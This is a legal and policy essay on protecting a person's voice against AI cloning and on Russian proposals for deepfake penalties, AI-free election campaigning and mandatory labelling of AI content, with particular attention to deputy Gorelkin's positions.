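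Bogustov (2026), in *О возможных механизмах охраны права гражданина на голос в национальном законодательстве Республики Беларусь*, finds that personal data law and performers' rights in Belarus together do not fully protect a person's voice against unauthorised use. The same seems to be true in Russia.

### Hard cases

#### The voice actor

Alyona Andronova, a Russian voice actor, sued Tinkoff Bank in 2023. *How to protect your voice?* on prog.world traces the dispute to a 2019 agreement. Andronova says she recorded speech for the bank's own use and that the bank later let outsiders generate speech in her voice. The outcome is unclear, so the case is not good evidence of how Russian courts would treat a right to one's voice.

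The contract would matter under all three models. Under a personal right, Andronova's claim would depend on whether she had consented to a public speech service, though the fee exception in the 2024 bill might defeat it before that question arose. Under a licence, the claim would depend on how broadly the permitted uses were worded. Personal data law could be her best option, because consent to process data for one purpose does not normally extend to another. She could argue that offering her voice to the public is a different purpose from running the bank's own phone line.

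#### The human impersonator

If the furniture shop hires a skilled mimic, the director has no clear claim under any of the models. The recording contains the mimic's voice, the performance is his, and the shop has not processed any data about her. An American court allowed such a claim in 1988, after Ford's advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a car commercial. But that decision concerned the deliberate imitation of a widely known professional voice, and the director is not famous.

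Protecting a person's manner of speaking would bring mimics closer to liability. In *Prosody in the Legal Protection of the Human Voice* (2025), Artem Budnik, a student at the Bauman technical university in Moscow, examines protection for prosody, the rhythm, stress and melody of speech. Prosody is a large part of what makes a voice recognisable, but comedians also copy it, so a rule that covered it would need a generous exception for parody.

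#### Two people who sound alike

In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a voice from ChatGPT after the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it resembled hers. The company said that another actor had recorded it in her own natural voice. If that is right, a law that protects the sound of a voice would let Johansson, the more famous actor, stop the other from selling her own voice. A fairer law would protect the person whose recordings the company used to build the voice.

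Only the developer is likely to know whose recordings were used to train the software. The director, for example, cannot inspect the shop's software to find out whether her conference talk was used. The courts could handle this as they do with images, by requiring the claimant to show a close resemblance and the defendant to show where the voice came from. Companies would then have a reason to keep records of their training material.

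#### The untraceable fraudster

Civil law helps least in the kind of case that made deepfakes a political issue. If a fraudster abroad calls a mother using her daughter's cloned voice, the daughter may have a valid right to her voice but nobody to sue, and there is probably no recording to remove. Gorelkin's remark about labelling, quoted in Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026), reflects the same difficulty. He said that scammers "would not label anything", and people who ignore a duty to label will not ask for consent either. The mother has better prospects under the anti-fraud package, since her bank and mobile operator are easy to find. The daughter could in theory sue the cloning service, if it operates in Russia and the law required it to check for consent.

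### Objections to a voice right

A right to one's voice may be worth having even if it fails against fraudsters, because many of the people who misuse voices do so openly. Advertisers, studios and speech companies can be sued and made to pay damages, and most of them will obey a court order.

Writing a rule on voices into law would help honest companies as well as claimants. Judges could already extend the rule on images to voices, so some lawyers may think a new article unnecessary, but different courts could reach different answers. No court has yet drawn this analogy, so a company deciding whether to clone an actor's voice cannot plan around it.

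A more serious worry is that the right would be too broad. A rule about voices in general also covers ordinary recordings, so a podcaster or a local historian using old tapes might need permission from everyone who speaks. The exception for public interests would cover only some of this work. Limiting the right to synthesised speech would solve most of the problem, but claimants would again have to prove that a machine produced the voice.

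Companies could also object that consent is too unreliable a basis for an expensive product. The Supreme Court's guidance on images lets people withdraw consent at any time, and if the same rule applied to voices, an actor could force a bank to replace its telephone assistant. But the guidance also lets the other party claim its losses from the person who withdraws, so most actors would think carefully first.

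### The draft amendments of August 2026

The Civil Code amendments drafted in August 2026 would help some voice actors but would not create a right to one's voice. They came from a working group of the presidential council on civil legislation, which Pavel Krasheninnikov leads. Nothing suggests that Gorelkin took part. When the council set up the group in July, its first concern was copyright, according to Российская газета.

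Russia's framework law on AI, adopted that month, allows developers to train certain Russian foundation models without asking rightsholders. Ведомости reported that the draft would remove that exception and treat training as a use of copyright and related rights. Related rights include those in performances and sound recordings, so the change would cover an actor's recorded work. The rightsholder could publicly forbid training or, without a ban or a separate agreement, receive payment. The rightsholder will often be the studio, which may be willing to accept payment rather than forbid training.

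The draft would protect an actor who wants nobody to clone her voice much less than the 2024 voice bill. The bill would have required developers to get her consent first, whereas the draft would let them proceed unless the rightsholder had objected. The reported text also does not give the director a claim over her voice or change Article 152.1 on images.

On 12 November 2026 the council considered what appears to be a later version, planned to take effect on 1 March 2027. According to Парламентская газета, it would extend the freedom to copy works for personal use to cover work with AI models, and recognise rights in AI-generated results where a human made a creative contribution. Together, these rules could give someone who writes and edits a radio play in the director's cloned voice rights in the recording, while the director would still have no clear right to the voice.

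## How far the law should reach: elections, labelling and lawful uses

In September 2024, Gorelkin suggested considering a complete ban on the use of AI in election campaigning, his most sweeping idea about the technology. RT reported that he thought electoral law could also include an aggravating factor. A ban would restrict AI even when nobody is deceived, while an aggravating factor would affect only people who had broken some other rule.

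He did not say how far the ban would go. Read literally, it would stop a candidate from asking a chatbot to edit a leaflet or generating a picture of the bridge she promises to build, though neither is a deepfake. Most breaches of campaign rules in Russia are administrative offences, which normally lead to a fine, and Article 63 of the Criminal Code does not apply to them, so the aggravating factor would need its own provision.

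Campaign deepfakes were already unlawful when Gorelkin spoke in 2024. That June, the Supreme Court had told judges in Resolution No. 17 that using deepfakes in campaigning breaches Article 5.12 of the Code of Administrative Offences, which deals with improper campaign materials. A complete ban would therefore mainly have extended the prohibition to harmless uses.

### The election law of May 2026

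The law that Vladimir Putin signed on 2 May 2026 took a different line. Press reports such as Business Magazine's usually describe it as a law about AI, but the rule is a good deal wider than that. In June the Irkutsk regional assembly began writing what appears to be the same rule into its own election laws. Its bill, in Законодательное Собрание Иркутской области's *О проекте закона Иркутской области № ПЗ-1666* (2026), allows a person's image or voice in campaign material in only three cases:

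- A party may use those of a candidate it has nominated.
- A candidate may use their own.
- Either may use those of an adult Russian citizen who has consented in writing and is free of certain restrictions on electoral rights, such as those on people in prison.

The bill forbids every other human image or voice, including those of dead and fictional people, whether or not software produced them. The campaign must file proof of consent with the election commission along with the material.

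The first known enforcement concerned a photograph of a Lenin monument. Meduza's *Russian region bars Communist Party from using Lenin in campaign materials* (2026) reports that the Communist Party reprinted 20,000 newspapers in the Tyumen region after a member of the regional election commission objected to the picture. The commission confirmed that campaign materials cannot show dead people "in any form, whether a monument or a painting".

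The Irkutsk bill also treats living people oddly. As worded, it requires a candidate to get a rival's written consent to show the rival's face, whether in a deepfake or in a genuine news clip of a broken promise. But a party does not need written consent from its own candidates, so it could apparently generate a speech its candidate never gave, and this would not break the rule. The candidate might still have a civil claim over her image.

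Gorelkin's ban and the law therefore overlap less than one might expect. His ban would have allowed the picture of the statue but not a candidate's digital double, which the law allows.

Gorelkin does not seem to have commented on the law. Every faction except the Communists backed the bill at first reading, according to www1.ru's *Neuro-Zhirinovsky will not be allowed to campaign in elections* (2026). That includes his own party's faction, but its vote is weak evidence of what one deputy thinks. The LDPR also supported the bill, even though it would stop the party from campaigning with a digital version of its late leader, Vladimir Zhirinovsky.

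### Senator Kozhin's draft

In mid-March 2026 Senator Vladimir Kozhin sent the government a draft that goes well beyond elections. According to www1.ru's *Penalties for deepfakes are being prepared in Russia*, it would ban creating, storing or distributing a deepfake of someone without their consent. This would be a separate offence, so prosecutors would not have to prove fraud or any other crime. The maker would have to prove consent.

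The draft makes exceptions for private use, for defence and law enforcement, for deepfakes of dead people made with the family's consent, and for parody that states its purpose, author and date. It also exempts anyone who reuses a published deepfake unchanged and gives its source and date. This last exception looks like a mistake because, unless the text limits it to lawful originals, it would protect people who knowingly spread malicious deepfakes if they gave the source and date.

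Minor breaches would lead to fines, starting at 9,000 roubles for a private citizen. A deepfake that seriously harmed someone's reputation or privacy would be a crime, with a maximum of three years in prison if, among other things, the offender used the internet. That maximum would usually apply, since nearly everyone who spreads a deepfake uses the internet. It would rise to five years for cases involving children or pornography. Oddly, the penalty would be higher still for a deepfake of a government official, at three to seven years.

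The draft does not appear to have reached the Duma by December 2026, and no comment on it by Gorelkin is easy to find.

### Labelling

Of these measures, Gorelkin has taken his clearest position on mandatory labelling, which he opposes. The main bill, No. 1069302-8, came from the deputies Dmitry Gusev, Alexei Zhuravlev and Mikhail Delyagin. A companion bill, which KKMP also describes, would have penalised people who left the label off. The Duma rejected the main bill on 10 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Duma rejected Bill amending Law on Information* (2026).

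Gusev told the chamber that 70% of citizens cannot tell an AI-generated video from a real one, and that a label would be easy to check and cost nothing. Gorelkin replied that the measure would be hard to implement. According to the summary of his speech in Sostav's *Госдума отклонила законопроект об обязательной маркировке ИИ-контента* (2026), he objected that the bill did not specify at what stages people should add the label or who would answer for its accuracy. He had been blunter in April, when Business Magazine quoted him as saying, "We would have to label 90% of the entire internet".

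The June objection is stronger. If a phone automatically sharpens a video, an editor removes the background noise with an AI tool, and a friend reposts the result, it is not obvious who should add the label or whether the video needs one. The 90% figure is harder to defend. Sostav says the bill also covers text and images, but KKMP and Digital Policy Alert both describe it as a bill about video.

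Gorelkin's committee colleague Andrei Svintsov gave a more careful version of the argument in August. In Говорит Москва's *Депутат ГД назвал бессмысленной идею маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026), he points out that even an ordinary photo filter uses a simple form of AI, so everything would end up with a label. Labelling every holiday video would not help the accountant decide whether the video from her director is fake. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring labels only on realistic depictions of real people, but then they would need the definition of a deepfake that Gorelkin asked for in 2024.

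The digital ministry's draft AI law included mandatory labelling in March 2026, but www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported in June that developers and platforms would only have to give users the option to label. The president signed that version in July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Large platforms have until 1 March 2027 to make labelling technically possible, the deputy Anton Nemkin told RT in October, so this duty had not yet begun in December 2026. Gorelkin does not seem to have said whether he likes the compromise, though it avoids the enforcement problem he worried about because users don't have to label anything.

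Two proposals in August would have brought the duty back:

- The working group on the Civil Code wanted to make users label AI-made images, audio and video, in a format set by the state, according to CNews. It had not yet decided on a penalty. It is unclear whether the duty to label survived in the version that the presidential council discussed in November.
- Nina Ostanina and three other deputies introduced a bill that would put the duty on whoever provides access to a large AI model, as Парламентская газета reported. There is no sign that the Duma had voted on it by December.

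Gorelkin has apparently not commented on either. His point about scammers is a strong argument against the working group's version, which relies on the person who made the fake to label it. Alexander Tokarenko, an information security specialist, made the same point on the radio station Говорит Москва and added that a false sense of security is worse than a false sense of danger. If most AI videos carry a label, people may start to trust unlabelled ones.

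Tokarenko thought a label might work if developers built it into the AI itself. Ostanina's bill takes a similar approach, but it covers only "large fundamental models". The AI law defines these as programs that perform many intellectual tasks at a human level and have at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A voice-cloning program performs one task and can be much smaller, so the tool in the fake boss call might be exempt.

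### Gorelkin on other technologies

Gorelkin's remarks on two other subjects help to explain his general approach. In July 2025 he defended criminal liability for people who hand over SIM cards and online accounts. www1.ru's *Пользователям Steam и PSN можно выдохнуть* quotes him as saying that it would apply only where the handover led to a crime or served terrorist or extremist purposes, and he said that lawful services renting out video game accounts had nothing to fear. He took the same view of VPNs, which hide a user's location and can get around website blocks. People could use them for any legitimate purpose, he said, but using one to commit a crime would be an aggravating circumstance.

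This is very close to the rule on AI that Gorelkin had mentioned the year before. Applied to deepfakes, that rule would not restrict the voice actor's licensed clone and would punish the fraudster more heavily. A complete ban on AI in campaigning does not fit this reasoning, because it would cover lawful uses too. Perhaps he thinks elections are a special case, or perhaps he has dropped the idea of a ban, which he only ever suggested considering.

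In his second remark, in October 2026, Gorelkin called for human review of AI decisions, which would put limits on organisations that use AI lawfully. He thought review was especially important for dismissals, loans and benefits, and he also wanted organisations to warn people when an algorithm helps to assess them. According to RT, the proposal would allow 30 days for the review, and the specialist would have to write a short justification instead of just agreeing with the program. He was probably trying to fill a gap in the new law, because the digital ministry had removed provisions on user rights from the AI bill in June (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Digital Development excluded user right provisions from Bill*, 2026).

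Gorelkin accepts duties for law-abiding organisations such as a bank or an employer, which an inspector can find and check, but he opposed a duty on everyone who posts a video. Neither remark was about deepfakes, and he may not see the connection.

### Three lawful uses

The table shows how four rules would apply to uses that most people would probably want to allow. The satirist is a private person who posts the clip during an election campaign. The labelling column assumes that the rejected bill covered all three uses.

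| Use | Complete AI ban in campaigning | Election law of May 2026 | Kozhin's draft | Mandatory labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satirical deepfake of a candidate | Illegal if it counts as campaigning | Illegal without the candidate's consent if it counts as campaigning | Legal if it states its purpose, author and date | Legal with a label |
| Film recreating a dead actor with the heirs' consent | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal with a label |
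| Candidate's own avatar | Illegal | Legal | Legal | Legal with a label |

#### Satire

Suppose a student clones the voice of a governor who is running for re-election and posts a clip of him singing about potholes. The Supreme Court's resolution describes campaigning as activity during a campaign that aims to make people vote for or against someone, or has that effect. If the student adds "vote him out", the clip is clearly campaigning. Without those words it is probably just a joke, but it may still change some votes, so the student cannot be sure it isn't campaigning. The resolution also makes clear that ordinary people can be liable under Article 5.12 for spreading unlawful campaign material online.

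Kozhin's draft would let someone post a deepfake mocking a governor if he put his name on it, but people who mock governors sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous. If he didn't name himself and a court found that the clip had seriously harmed the governor's reputation, he could face the penalty range for deepfakes of officials, which starts at three years.

How far the law reaches also depends on how it defines a deepfake. Шомова (2025), in *«Ах, обмануть меня не трудно…»*, treats a deepfake primarily as a technology and only secondarily as an attempt at disinformation. She therefore includes openly artificial political clips, and mentions the fake Queen Elizabeth II who gave a Christmas message on Britain's Channel 4 in 2020. A law based on her definition would need an exception for satire. Defining deepfakes by their power to deceive would avoid the need for that exception, but courts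 would then have to decide whether viewers could tell that a clip was fake. Gorelkin has not said which definition he would choose.

#### The dead actor

The film is the easiest case, because the heirs can consent under the existing rule on images and could also do so under Kozhin's draft. But Elena Ostanina (2025), in *Natural Person's Posthumous Image Protection and the Scope of Heir Discretion*, notes that the law can go on protecting a person's honour, dignity and privacy after death, so a film that humiliated the actor might still be open to challenge even if the heirs had consented. The election law would forbid a party from using a scene from the film in a campaign advertisement, whatever the heirs said.

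#### The candidate's avatar

A candidate might use an avatar to address voters in a language she does not speak. She approves every word, so the avatar does not misrepresent her views, and a complete ban would remove a useful tool for little benefit. But voters who talk to a live avatar may think they are talking to her, and the Irkutsk text does not require the campaign to tell them they are not. Mandatory labelling would make sense here, and Gorelkin's objections to it are weak in this case because the campaign is easy to identify and already has to submit its materials to the election commission.

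### The case for broad rules and the case against

www1.ru's *AI and Elections* (2025) reports that Ella Pamfilova, who heads the Central Election Commission, called in July 2025 for legislation that goes "far beyond the electoral processes". She warned that people could fake evidence of electoral violations and so undermine confidence in the result. Her example exposes a gap in the law that followed, because a fake video of officials stuffing a ballot box need not urge anyone to vote for or against a candidate and so may not be campaign material.

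Лёвенстайн (2025), in *Сделаем Америку снова фальшивой?*, argues that the United States could ban deepfakes of federal candidates in political advertising without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. This argument does not support banning all AI in campaigning, and the proposed ban would not have applied to the picture of the Lenin statue.

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has defended light regulation of AI on economic grounds. He told the Duma that the government's AI bill was not meant to ban things and that it balanced preventing risks against growing the industry, according to the Communist Party's Moscow newspaper (KPRF, 2026). This is a reason to regulate developers lightly, but it has little bearing on how the law should treat someone who uses their products to deceive.

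The more serious objection, made by the American free-speech group FIRE, is that broad rules endanger political speech. FIRE opposed a Virginia bill that would have penalised people merely for sharing certain realistic AI-made media of candidates to influence an election, and pointed out that a court had quickly blocked similar restrictions in California. The man who challenged the California restrictions had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, so the danger to satire was real.

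Russian courts are much less likely to block an election law on these grounds, so the law's text has to protect satirists and critics. Pamfilova's example shows why. If an observer films real ballot-stuffing, officials have an interest in calling the video a deepfake. If they persuaded a court that it was one, the observer would have to prove under Kozhin's draft that the people stuffing the ballot box had consented to appear in the video.
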